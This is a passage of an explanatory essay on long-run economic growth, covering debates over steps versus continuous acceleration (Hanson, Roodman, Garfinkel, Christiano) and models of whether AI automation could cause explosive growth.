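The match up to 2019 is expected, since Philippon estimated the addition from those years. Since then, output per hour has grown considerably faster than the model implies and is now about 5 per cent above the model's path. Gordon's forecast of 1.2 per cent a year for 2015–2040 also looks too low so far, though his forecast was for the whole economy, where output per hour usually grows more slowly than in business. But output per hour also rises when firms buy more equipment, so these figures alone do not show that technology is advancing faster.

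Britain has done less well over the same years. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026) report in *Q3 2026* that output per hour rose by 2.5 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026 but was only 8.8 per cent above its 2019 level, a rise of about 1.2 per cent a year. These figures use a new method of counting hours. The older method counts more hours and shows slower growth.

A rough rule shows how long a change of trend takes to stand out from normal ups and downs. If the old trend is known and each year's fluctuation is independent of the last,

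years needed = (2 × typical yearly fluctuation / change in trend)².

Philippon puts the typical fluctuation in American productivity growth since the Second World War at 1.5 percentage points. With fluctuations that large, a one-point rise in the trend would take nine years to detect, and a rise from 1.5 to 2.1 per cent would take 25. Fluctuations have become smaller since 1980, and if they are now one point, the smaller rise would take 11 years to detect. The faster American growth since late 2019 has lasted less than seven years, which is too short to detect a rise of that size.

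Jones and colleagues estimate that it takes 10 to 12 years to tell additive from exponential growth when productivity starts out growing by 2 per cent a year, provided that the trend does not change. A break in the trend can take longer to recognise. Philippon's calculations suggest that a statistician in 1830 with modern estimates of British output would not have noticed until about 1850 that growth had sped up.

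## Steps or continuous acceleration: the dispute over the 12,000-year record

The two centuries of fairly steady growth at the frontier are a small part of the 12,000 years since people began to farm. The growth rate of world output rose over that period from about 0.04 per cent a year to about 3 per cent. One reading is that it jumped twice, when farming replaced hunting and when industry overtook farming, and changed little in between. The other is that it rose all along as the economy got bigger, and the two revolutions were fluctuations around a single accelerating trend. Today's steady growth is normal on the first reading but looks like a pause on the second.

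### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson quantified the first reading in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). He treated world output as the sum of several parts, each growing exponentially at its own fixed rate. A fast-growing part that starts small can take a long time to noticeably affect total growth. If farming starts as 1 per cent of an economy and doubles every 900 years while the rest doesn't grow, it takes about 6,000 years to equal the rest. Within a few more doublings, the total growth rate approaches farming's own.

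Hanson used DeLong's series for world output but replaced its oldest figures with newer ones, which start from 10,000 people two million years ago. An ordinary sum needed four parts to fit well. He also tried a more flexible formula,

Y = (X₁^a + X₂^a)^(1/a),

in which X₁ and X₂ are the old and new parts and a sets how abruptly one takes over from the other. (If a is 1, this is an ordinary sum.) With this formula, which Hanson preferred, three parts were enough.

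| Growth mode | Doubling time, ordinary sum | Became largest | Doubling time, flexible formula | Became largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson found it hard to say what the mode with a doubling time of 58 years represented. It seems to be needed only because the Industrial Revolution was too gradual for an ordinary sum of the other modes to fit. The flexible formula fits both transitions by setting a at 2.4 for the change to farming, which makes it abrupt, and at 0.094 for the change to industry, which makes it very slow. Hanson explains the difference by saying that hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour, while industry and farming helped each other.

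The average error was 1.8 per cent for Hanson's sum and 1.7 per cent for his flexible formula, compared with 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But a simple hyperbola would be expected to fit less well, because it has only three adjustable numbers, while Hanson's formulas each have eight (in the sum, a starting size and a growth rate for each of four parts).

The doubling time for hunting depends almost entirely on two figures. Going from 10,000 people to the usual estimate of 4 million in 10,000 BC takes 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years. Roodman objects that the 10,000 comes from genetic evidence about the ancestors of people alive today, and those ancestors may have been only part of the population at the time. He also found an arithmetic error behind Hanson's figure of half a million people in about 750,000 BC. The source paper multiplies an area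 by a density, and the correct product is 9.65 million.

### A next mode measured in weeks

Hanson then estimated how quickly the economy would double in a further mode if it resembled the earlier ones. In his preferred version, farming doubled about 240 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 145 times as fast as farming. For a third ratio, he compared hunting with the growth of the largest animal brains, which had doubled roughly every 34 million years, and got about 150. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

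Three is a very small number of cases, and the one about brains does not concern an economy. The apparent regularity also depends on the formula. In the ordinary sum, the successive ratios are about 150, 270, 15 and 4, so the next doubling time could be anything from 0.05 to 4 years. Hanson's forecasts changed accordingly. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), his email announcing the first results, gave a range of one month to four years. In the abstract of the final version, Hanson writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

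The date of the next growth mode is even less certain than its speed. The preferred version put its arrival in 1976 or 1996, assuming that industry would first multiply output as much as farming or hunting had. Both dates had passed when Hanson revised the paper. Other ways of counting gave dates between 2067 and 2120.

Hanson tested his formulas by fitting them to data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century. Output in his series grew 37-fold over that century. The ordinary sum forecast 35-fold growth, and the preferred version forecast 22-fold.

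Both versions of Hanson's model fit the twenty-first century less well. The preferred version implies growth of nearly 6 per cent a year at the crossover in 2020, midway between the farming and industrial rates and still rising. The ordinary sum of exponentials implies 4.7 per cent. The United Nations projects 2.5 per cent for 2026. Part of the gap arises because the data Hanson used include DeLong's extra fourfold increase for new goods since 1800, which adds 0.7 percentage points a year to growth. Most of the gap remains unexplained.

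He also suggested where to look for a new mode before it becomes large. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. If science drove industrial growth, someone could have seen the modern growth rate in a tiny part of the economy long before it showed in the total. But many small things grow fast and then stop, and picking the right one in 1750 would have been much harder than it is in hindsight.

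### Growth as a random process

David Roodman wrote the fullest statistical version of the continuous reading in June 2020 and posted it to the preprint server arXiv in May 2026. His model is roughly

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shock.

The first term is the hyperbolic formula, with the scale exponent B. The constant δ allows for steady losses, as when people forget skills or tools wear out. The random shocks have lasting effects. For example, a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth. Because the shocks are random, each run of the model is one possible history. Roodman plotted twenty runs, all starting from the world output of 10,000 BCE. Output reached infinity by 3000 BCE in one run and had not done so by 5000 CE in others.

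He estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 per cent. Exponential growth, with B at zero, fits far worse. Starting from output in 2019, output reaches infinity by 2047 in half of the simulations, and the probability that it never does is about 10⁻⁶⁹. That probability assumes that the formula is right and will stay right, and the chance that it is wrong is vastly larger than 10⁻⁶⁹.

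Roodman repeated the estimate with other data.

| Data | B | Median year of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| World output from 10,000 BCE, by decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, stopping in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| The same to 2019, with yearly data after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| World output from 1 million BCE, by decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Population from 10,000 BCE, by decade after 1950 | 0.56 | 2175 |

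B is well above zero in every row, but the projected date of infinity is much less stable. Adding the nineteen years of data from 2000 to 2019 moved it from 2031 to 2047, so it was still 28 years away in 2019, compared with 31 years in 2000.

Roodman's results change little if the ancient output figures are all too high or all too low. He scaled output up or down by as much as a factor of 2.7 in 10,000 BCE, and by progressively less towards the present. B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, and the date between 2043 and 2050. Because the test moves all the old figures in the same direction, it can't show what happens if one of them is wrong and its neighbours are right.

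### Too fast in 1820, too slow since 1990

A fairer test is to fit the model only to earlier data and see how well it predicts what came next. Roodman fitted it to output up to 1700 and simulated thousands of histories forward to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of them. He then added the 1820 figure to the data and predicted 1870, and repeated this for each later date. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile of the predictions, while the four latest figures, all since 1990, were low relative to them.

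If the model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly and independent of one another. The chance of three in a row above 90 would be one in a thousand for any three dates chosen in advance. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. A smooth curve drawn through a step change would produce this kind of error, with actual growth faster than the curve predicts during the step and slower afterwards.

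The world economy has recently grown much more slowly than a hyperbolic path implies. On that path, the growth rate is 1 divided by the product of B and the number of years left until 2047. With B at 0.55 and twenty years left, the economy would now be growing by about 9 per cent a year, more than three times the projected rate for 2026.

### Instability instead of infinity

Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the economy is unstable, not as a forecast. He thinks no formula so simple can describe what happens as growth speeds up, because inventions take time to spread, people change how much they invest, and energy and natural resources are limited. In one simulation, economic activity used up a natural resource that slowly renews itself. Output shot up as before, then fell almost to zero when the resource ran out. He concludes that world output might spike, plunge or do both, and that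 economists have concentrated too much on steady growth.

The argument from theory is stronger than the date. In Solow's model of modern growth, population and technology grow at fixed rates set outside the model, so steady growth is an assumption. Roodman gives an example of what happens without that assumption. An economy has one unit each of four inputs (labour, capital, skills and technology) and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. The next generation can therefore add four units to each input, where the first added one. Each input rises from two to six, and output rises to 36 (6 × 6), a ninefold increase after the first generation's fourfold one.

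This can happen even when ideas are getting harder to find. If we leave out some smaller effects, the condition for explosive growth in Roodman's equations is

weight of the other inputs that grow with output + 1 / (2 − φ) > 1,

where φ, as before, measures how much existing technology helps with new invention. His illustrative weights are 0.3 each for capital, skills and population. The American evidence of Bloom and colleagues implies a φ of about −2, so the total is 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15, and growth explodes.

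That total assumes that population grows with output, which was true for most of history but is not true now. Without this feedback, the total is 0.85 and growth stabilizes. If φ were above −0.5, growth would explode even without the feedback. Roodman's case for instability today therefore depends on φ, which economists have measured badly, but his case for instability in a Malthusian world is much stronger.

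### Guesses and radiocarbon

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) asked whether the figures for the period before 1700 show any acceleration. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Other compilations are no better supported. The notes for *What We Owe the Future* describe the method behind all six of the population datasets they considered as "educated guess-work".

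Taking the figures at face value, Garfinkel fitted the hyperbolic formula to population from 10,000 BC to 1700. The range for the scale exponent was about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero (exponential growth) and very nearly includes Roodman's 0.55, but excludes Kremer's estimate of 1. As Garfinkel added later data, the exponent became clearly positive only when the data reached about 1750. Giving more weight to longer periods made it positive much earlier, but mainly because of a single figure, the slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BC, when farming was just beginning.

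After 1750 the test can no longer distinguish continuous acceleration from a step change, because both produce a positive exponent. If population had stood still until 1700 and then grown at a constant 2 per cent a year, the formula would give a positive exponent. A good fit to the whole record is therefore weak evidence about whether growth was speeding up before the Industrial Revolution.

Garfinkel also looked at archaeological series that he believed nobody had used in this debate. Archaeologists date charcoal, bones and other remains by their radiocarbon, count how many come from each century, and correct for the loss of older material. More remains should mean more people. In many regions the counts rise steeply over a short period and then level off or fall. Researchers often link the rise to the start of intensive farming. In the millennia with these rises, population grew about as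 fast as it did between the years 1 and 1500, according to the usual estimates, so growth just before the Industrial Revolution may not have been unusually fast.

This evidence favours steps, but only weakly. Garfinkel read the pattern from published graphs and did no statistical analysis. People who settle down and farm may leave more charcoal and rubbish per head, so remains could increase faster than population. Garfinkel put the chance that the series are useless for this question at about one in three. His critics also pointed out that the spikes come at different times in different places, and that a continuous process with large random shocks would produce spikes too. Where archaeologists date the start of intensive farming by the rise in remains, using that rise to show that farming increased population is circular.

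### One number in the year 1

The world's population in the year 1 is uncertain, and the estimate used can determine whether population growth appears to have sped up before 1500. Suppose the world had 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and 450 million in 1500, both close to the usual estimates. The table shows the average growth rates before and after the year 1 for four possible populations in that year.

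| Population in year 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BCE to 1 | Growth per year, 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 0.038% | 0.065% |
| 231 million | 0.041% | 0.044% |
| 243 million | 0.041% | 0.041% |
| 300 million | 0.043% | 0.027% |

If the world had 170 million people in the year 1, as McEvedy and Jones estimate, growth was almost three-quarters faster after that year than before it, whereas a population of 300 million would mean that growth slowed by more than a third. The threshold between speeding up and slowing down is about 243 million. The starting population of 4 million matters much less, since halving or doubling it moves the threshold only to about 222 or 266 million, respectively.

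Published estimates of the population in the year 1 fall on both sides of the line. Maddison's 231 million is just below it and implies almost no change in growth. The demographer John Durand preferred a range of 270 to 330 million, all of it above. The HYDE database gives a margin of 75 per cent either way for that year, so an estimate of 170 million has a range of about 43 to 298 million. Roodman notes that published totals rarely differ by more than 30 per cent, but many compilers copied from one another, and adding 30 per cent to 231 million gives 300 million, which is above the line.

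Even with the lowest figure, growth does not accelerate smoothly. In Roodman's table, which uses 168 million for the year 1, population grew by 0.12 per cent a year in the thousand years before then and by less than 0.05 per cent in the thousand years after. The first row of the example shows acceleration only because it averages the fast growth of the first millennium BCE with nine millennia of slow growth. None of this affects the evidence for faster growth after 1500. Population grew by 0.27 per cent a year between 1500 and 1820, at least four times as fast as in any row of the example.

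### Counting parameters, and growth since 1500

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, accepted that if the population estimate for the year 1 were off by a factor of 1.5, there would be no evidence for acceleration before 1500. But he did not think this made steps more likely. The question would then rest on what seemed plausible beforehand and on the better data since 1500, and he thought both favoured continuous acceleration.

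Christiano's first reason was that a model with three exponential modes can place its jumps wherever they best fit the data, and a model with twice as many parameters should fit better even if it is wrong. To compare the two fairly, we must spread our initial confidence in "some set of steps" over all the possible dates and sizes, which leaves little for any particular set. He added that people take steps seriously mainly because historians speak of revolutions, and that Garfinkel could not consistently reject guesses about population while relying on that tradition.

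Another commenter found the argument from parameters only mildly convincing, and it can't settle much here. The simplest model is the best starting point when we know nothing else, but we know a good deal about how foragers, farmers and factory workers live. Garfinkel pointed out that foragers who keep moving cannot accumulate much equipment, and that before coal, nearly all energy came from plants and hardly anyone did organised research. He found it hard to believe that one formula with fixed parameters could describe all these societies.

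Christiano replied that a longer list of causes makes a sudden change less likely. If seven factors affect growth and each changes at a different time, total growth changes gradually. A jump requires something to make them change together. Garfinkel answered that they did change within a few centuries, and that some of them caused others. In Robert Allen's account, for example, trade raised English wages, high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and the new industries then made research profitable.

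Christiano's best evidence comes from the period since 1500. In Maddison's estimates, the growth rate of world output rose in several stages between 1500 and 1973. A single jump from one steady rate to another would not produce that pattern, and Hanson needed either an extra growth mode or a very slow transition to match it.

But sudden jumps in growth in separate countries can add up to a gradual rise for the world. Suppose there are five equally large economies, none of them growing. Every 40 years, growth in one of them jumps to 2.5 per cent a year and stays there. World growth is 0.5 per cent after the first jump, 1.4 per cent just after the second and 2.1 per cent just after the third, and it reaches 2.3 per cent before the fourth economy has moved. Anyone looking only at the total would see more than a century of accelerating growth. Sustained growth did begin at very different dates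 around the world, so this probably explains much of the gradual rise in world growth.

Garfinkel gave two further reasons not to rely on the shape of the curve after 1500. First, population figures for most of the world were guesses until 1800 or later. Second, potatoes and maize, which Europeans brought back from the Americas, raised populations across the Old World at the start of the period, and growth from this one-time exchange of crops can look like the early part of a hyperbola. China's population grew enormously as farmers planted these crops on land too poor for rice or wheat, but there was little sign of faster invention.

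### B above zero or B equal to one

Roodman's main objection, also in the comments on Garfinkel's essay, was that Garfinkel had tested the wrong claim. Under Garfinkel's "Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis", the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, which means a B of 1. Roodman's estimate of B was only 0.55, which still leads to a singularity, so evidence against a B of 1 is not evidence against acceleration. Garfinkel agreed that whether B is above zero was the more important question, and that his essay had conflated the two claims in places. He explained that the radiocarbon graphs were just good enough to distinguish a B of 0 from 1, but not from 0.5.

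Roodman also complained that hardly anyone in the debate had said what would count as a bad fit. Any curve fits any data if the errors can take any form. If a model's errors are independent, we can calculate how likely the data would be under that model and compare it with other models. If the errors stay on one side of the curve for long stretches, as they did in Roodman's own test, the model has the wrong shape. Garfinkel then proposed a minimum standard, though nobody has data good enough to apply it. Even with perfect data, he would not call the record consistent with hyperbolic growth if the best estimate of B for population from 5000 BC to 1700 were significantly below 0.5.

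Roodman and Garfinkel ended up close to agreement. Roodman wrote that growth may well have come in episodes, and that the episodes may all be over. Garfinkel called the two readings "at least comparably plausible" and said his doubts about continuous acceleration came mostly from history, not statistics. The Industrial Revolution began in a small part of Europe, although China had perhaps thirty times as many people as Britain, which is hard to explain if the number of inventors set the pace of growth. North Korea has grown far more slowly than South Korea for reasons that have nothing to do with size. If bad institutions can hold back one country for decades, similar obstacles could have held back every country before 1700.

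Supporters of continuous acceleration can attribute Britain's lead to chance. Random shocks in Roodman's model shift the take-off by centuries, so it matters little whether Europe or China went first. This is a fair reply, but a model that allows for so much chance is very hard to refute with one planet's history.

### What depends on the answer

Holden Karnofsky has used the long-run record to argue that growth could explode this century. In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, he writes that he thinks his conclusions would survive, with somewhat weaker support, if better data showed distinct steps. He argues that Hanson's modes also lead to an enormous acceleration, and that two past jumps are no reason to assume there will never be a third. He admits that the modes need not follow a regular pattern.

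Garfinkel similarly wrote that someone who knew only that growth had jumped twice should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50 per cent. That estimate has no time limit, and the chance for any one century depends on whether we measure time in years or in doublings of output. Two jumps in 12,000 years is one every 6,000 years, or a chance of less than 2 per cent per century. World output doubled between 15 and 16 times over the same period, which is about one jump for every eight doublings. At 2.5 per cent growth a year, output doubles three or four times in a century, which makes the chance more than a third.

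Christiano prefers to count in doublings because change of every kind seems to come faster when the economy grows faster. This is reasonable, but it assumes part of the continuous reading, that the pace of history depends on the pace of growth. Christiano also thought that several decades without acceleration had made continued stagnation more likely than the simple count implies.

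## The long-run record in arguments about AI and explosive growth

Counting past jumps in growth does not show what might cause another. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, develops at length the argument that AI might cause one. Davidson asked how likely explosive growth is by 2100, defining it as growth in world output of more than 30 per cent a year, roughly ten times the current rate.

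### From more people to more machines

Davidson starts from Kremer's loop, in which more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. In Davidson's account, the loop stopped around 1880, when parents in the richer countries began to have fewer children, and growth in output per person in the leading economies settled at around 2 per cent a year. If AI systems could do every job that people do, a growing economy could build more of these systems to work in it, and the loop would start again.

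Economists call an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Machines have always been accumulable, and workers were too until families shrank. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put the argument in two equations. The first is

Y = A × K^β.

K stands for everything that can be built with output, which would include AI workers, and β is the percentage by which output rises when K rises by 1 per cent. The second is Charles Jones's equation for technology, with research spending in place of the number of researchers. As before, ψ measures the effect of research effort and φ the effect of existing technology.

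If fixed shares of output go to research and to building K, growth accelerates when

β + ψ/(1 − φ) > 1.

To see why, suppose output doubles. K can eventually double too, which multiplies output by 2^β, and the extra research eventually multiplies technology by 2^(ψ/(1−φ)). If the two exponents add up to more than 1, output more than doubles in response, and each round of growth is bigger than the last.

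This condition already allows for ideas getting harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu put the second term at 0.32, based on American evidence from Bloom and colleagues. Today output can be used to build machines but not to make workers, so β is about 0.35, the total is 0.67, and growth does not accelerate. If AI replaced all labour and land had a weight of 0.1, β would be 0.9 and the total would be 1.22. Growth would accelerate at any β above 0.68, because the total would then exceed 1.

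The same 0.32 fits the distant past badly. In medieval England land had a weight of about 0.54, which leaves 0.46 for β. Adding 0.32 gives 0.78, too low for growth to accelerate even if population had absorbed all the extra output. With Kremer's values for ψ and φ, the second term is 2 instead, and growth accelerates easily. Either ideas used to be easier to find, or the American evidence, which relies on formal research budgets, overstates how hard invention is. Growth in an economy run by AI would accelerate with either number.

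### What an AI worker would have to cost

Growth could also explode with no technical progress at all, provided that AI workers were cheap. Erdil and Besiroglu's second model is

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3,

where A is fixed, L is the number of AI workers and K is now only ordinary capital. Firms spend a fixed share of output on more of both. From a common estimate of the brain's computing speed (10^15 operations a second) and the price of chips in 2023, they put the cost of an AI worker at $15,000. Growth then reaches 30 per cent a year if the economy saves 20 per cent of its output.

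The sums work out roughly like this. Each AI worker has $6,400 of equipment and produces $32,000 a year. Worker and equipment together cost $21,400. Saving a fifth of the output yields $6,400, or 30 per cent of that cost, so the stocks of workers and equipment both grow by 30 per cent in a year, and output grows with them. (An American worker today has over $400,000 of capital. In the model it pays to build more workers instead, because they are so cheap.)

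Growth in this model is proportional to the savings rate, and it falls as AI workers become more expensive.

| Cost of one AI worker | Growth per year if the economy saves 20% |
|---|---|
| $1,500 | 150% |
| $15,000 | 30% |
| $45,000 | 14% |
| $150,000 | 6% |

The bottom row uses an estimate of the brain's speed that is ten times as high, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth would then be unlikely at 2023 prices. The $45,000 row may reflect those prices most fairly. Erdil and Besiroglu divide a chip's computation over three years by its price and electricity bill, so $15,000 seems to buy one year of an AI worker's time, whereas the model's input should be the price of a worker that lasts. The table also leaves out wear on the chips and the cost of robot bodies. But the price of computation was halving about every two and a half years, fast enough to offset a threefold error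 in four years. A larger uncertainty is whether software will ever use computation as efficiently as the brain does.

### Which steps depend on history

That worked case uses no figures from before this century, so doubts about ancient populations do not affect it. Two earlier steps in the argument do depend on the historical record, and both remain in dispute: that growth was already accelerating before 1700, and that smaller families ended the acceleration. But the claim that replacing labour would make growth explode follows from the equations and does not depend on that record.

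History still helps Davidson's case. Nobody has seen the world economy grow by 30 per cent a year, and equations that describe growth of 2 per cent may not hold at that speed. But if a loop of this kind ran for thousands of years, then such loops can occur in real economies. Kremer's comparison of regions cut off by the rising sea is probably the best evidence that it did, because ranking the regions doesn't require figures for world output.

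History and growth theory cannot settle whether AI can replace nearly all labour. Davidson put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI arriving in time for explosive growth this century at over 30 per cent, and the chance of explosive growth if it does arrive at over a third, which gives an overall chance of over 10 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. By contrast, economists in a survey that Davidson cites expected, on average, that output per person would grow by 2.1 per cent a year until 2100, and all of them thought it 90 per cent likely that average annual growth would stay below 5 per cent. However, the survey did not give them information about AI or ask about explosive growth.

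### Tasks that stay slow

Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the next stage of automation, after steam, electricity and semiconductors. None of those earlier technologies made growth explode. Production needs many different tasks, and when machines make some of them cheap, the tasks that improve slowly limit total output. Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), points out that the computing power on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times that of the best machines of the early 1970s. American growth stayed near 2 per cent over that period.

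How much a slow task limits total output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for too little of another. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited output in a single task makes total output unlimited. If σ is below 1, the slower tasks still limit total output. For example, a hospital with instant paperwork still needs nurses. Economists call these limiting tasks weak links.

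Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set σ at 0.3. If AI did a share s of the economy's work infinitely well and nothing else changed, they calculate, output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

In one example, AI takes over all cognitive work, which is assumed to be a third of the economy, and output rises by less than a fifth.

Erdil and Besiroglu use a very similar model but get a hundredfold rise, with AI doing 90 per cent of tasks and σ at 0.5. They also assume that the workers and machines AI displaces move to the remaining tasks, which multiplies the result by a further 1/(1 − s). The table shows these effects separately.

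| Share of tasks AI takes over | σ | Output multiplied by, if nobody moves | If everybody moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| One third | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 10 | 100 |

Displaced clerks can't all become electricians immediately, so the true figure is probably between those in the last two columns, and closer to the right-hand one as time passes. Even a hundredfold rise counts as explosive growth only if it takes less than about 18 years.

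The value of σ is also disputed. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in the United States, which range from 0.45 to 0.87. In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation is itself one way that capital replaces labour, so those estimates may overstate how easily one task can stand in for another.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the coming decades. Automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation, so growth accelerates. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, the acceleration is slow: growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than under constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

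These numbers come from a March 2026 draft and are marked as subject to change. They depend on how many tasks firms automated in each decade, which Jones and Tonetti estimated by asking ChatGPT. They estimate that machines in American business have improved faster than people by at least 3.6 percentage points a year. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that lower bound falls to 0.1 percentage points.

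Erdil and Besiroglu observe that in weak-link models the last tasks to be automated are worth the most, so a steady pace of automation brings slow growth at first and very fast growth at the end. Jones, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), agrees that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, and concludes that the large gains will come late. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner and therefore forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the fastest scenario of the version of Jones and Tonetti's paper discussed there.

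Economists who study today's AI expect much less than either. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and a reply by Aghion and Bunel that raises it to 0.7. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, attribute the wide spread of forecasts mainly to different assumptions about AI. Most AI researchers expect machines that match people at almost any intellectual task, but most economists leave such machines out of their models.

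### Energy, land and regulation

An economy with no human bottlenecks would still need energy and land. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and that towns and buildings cover 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If land use rose in proportion to output, output could grow nearly 70-fold before the land ran out, which would take 16 years at 30 per cent a year. Explosive growth could therefore still happen, though the supply of land would limit how long it lasted.

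Heat may be a tighter limit on growth than the supply of energy. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Naudé calculates that output growth of 35 per cent a year, with energy use growing nine-tenths as fast, would boil the oceans in 26 years, but he divides by the wrong growth rate in the last step, and his assumptions give 30 years. On the same assumptions, waste heat would warm the planet by about 0.7°C after 13 years and by about 7°C after 21. Solar power adds less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway, and a richer economy might use less energy per dollar of output.

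Governments could also slow AI down. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because any country that allowed it would gain so much. They cite Britain's ban on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers, which smugglers evaded from the 1780s onwards and Parliament had abandoned by the 1840s. But that ban was meant to keep technology from foreigners, so it is weaker evidence about rules that governments impose at home because their own citizens are afraid, as many have done with nuclear power.

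Delay alone might be enough to prevent explosive growth. A 10,000-fold rise in output averages 30 per cent a year if it takes 35 years, but only 12 per cent if it takes 80.

### Why even 2 per cent growth must end

Karnofsky argues in *This Can't Go On* that the growth we are used to can't last, even though it sounds far less absurd than growth of 30 per cent a year. At 2 per cent a year, the world economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size in 8,200 years. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Growth must eventually slow down, collapse, or speed up and reach its limits sooner. An economy that doubled every year would reach those limits in about 250 years.

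Some readers replied that life could keep getting better without using more materials, and Karnofsky answered them in a sequel, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. Horii's model gives their reply some support, because measured output in the model can grow forever even though the quantity of each good does not. The number of atoms therefore does not strictly cap gross world product.

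Even if Karnofsky is right about the distant future, his argument does not establish what will happen to growth this century. It is equally consistent with explosive growth and with growth that fades over several hundred years, as it would in Philippon's model.

### Acceleration without a singularity

Many models of explosive growth reach infinity at a definite date, which makes them easy to dismiss. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, shows that growth can keep accelerating without doing so. Ord models the capability of AI systems that help to build better AI systems, not economic output. Capability keeps accelerating but stays finite at every date if each doubling adds the same amount to its growth rate, much as in Ronald Lee's 1988 model.

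A singularity becomes even harder to reach once we allow for the time each round of improvement takes. Suppose the first round takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 4, and so on, with round n taking 12/n months. The total time grows without limit, so capability never becomes infinite, however much each round adds. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years, and capability becomes infinite at the end of them even if each round adds the same fixed amount. Ord proves that, in general, a singularity requires the time per round to shrink fast enough that all the rounds take a finite total time, and capability to grow without limit over those rounds.

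The old loop between people and ideas could never have met this condition, because a child takes many years to grow up and invent anything. Loops that run through AI also have a minimum time per round. Ord notes that designing a new generation of chip-making equipment can take decades and improving the way a model is trained can take months. When the time per round stops shrinking, growth that adds a fixed percentage per round settles at a steady exponential rate and never reaches infinity. That rate could still be very high. For example, an economy growing by 30 per cent a year doubles every 2.6 years.

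### Whether the Industrial Revolution was a fluke

Forecasts that count past jumps in growth assume that such jumps are reasonably common, but Naudé thinks the Industrial Revolution was very unlikely. He borrows the astrophysicist Brandon Carter's model of why intelligent life appeared so late in the Earth's history. If an event requires k improbable steps, the chance that all of them have happened by time t is proportional to t^k. An event that needs one such step is as likely to come in the first tenth of the available time as in the last. If it needs six and happens at all, it has a 47 per cent chance of coming in the last tenth.

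Naudé assumes six steps, but when he fits the formula to world output between the years 1 and 1700, he gets 0.6. He then calculates what output in those centuries would need to have been for the formula to give six. Because he derived these output figures from the assumption of six steps, they can't support it.

Industrialisation began only once, but this is poor evidence that it was improbable, because it spread from Britain to neighbouring countries within decades and left nobody else time to develop it independently. Farming and cities arose separately in the Old World and the Americas, where the sea prevented copying. If industrialisation was a fluke anyway, forecasts based on counting past jumps in growth become less convincing. The argument that AI would restore a feedback loop in growth is less vulnerable to this objection, because it requires a particular kind of machine rather than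 another lucky accident.

### Forecasts and growth in late 2026

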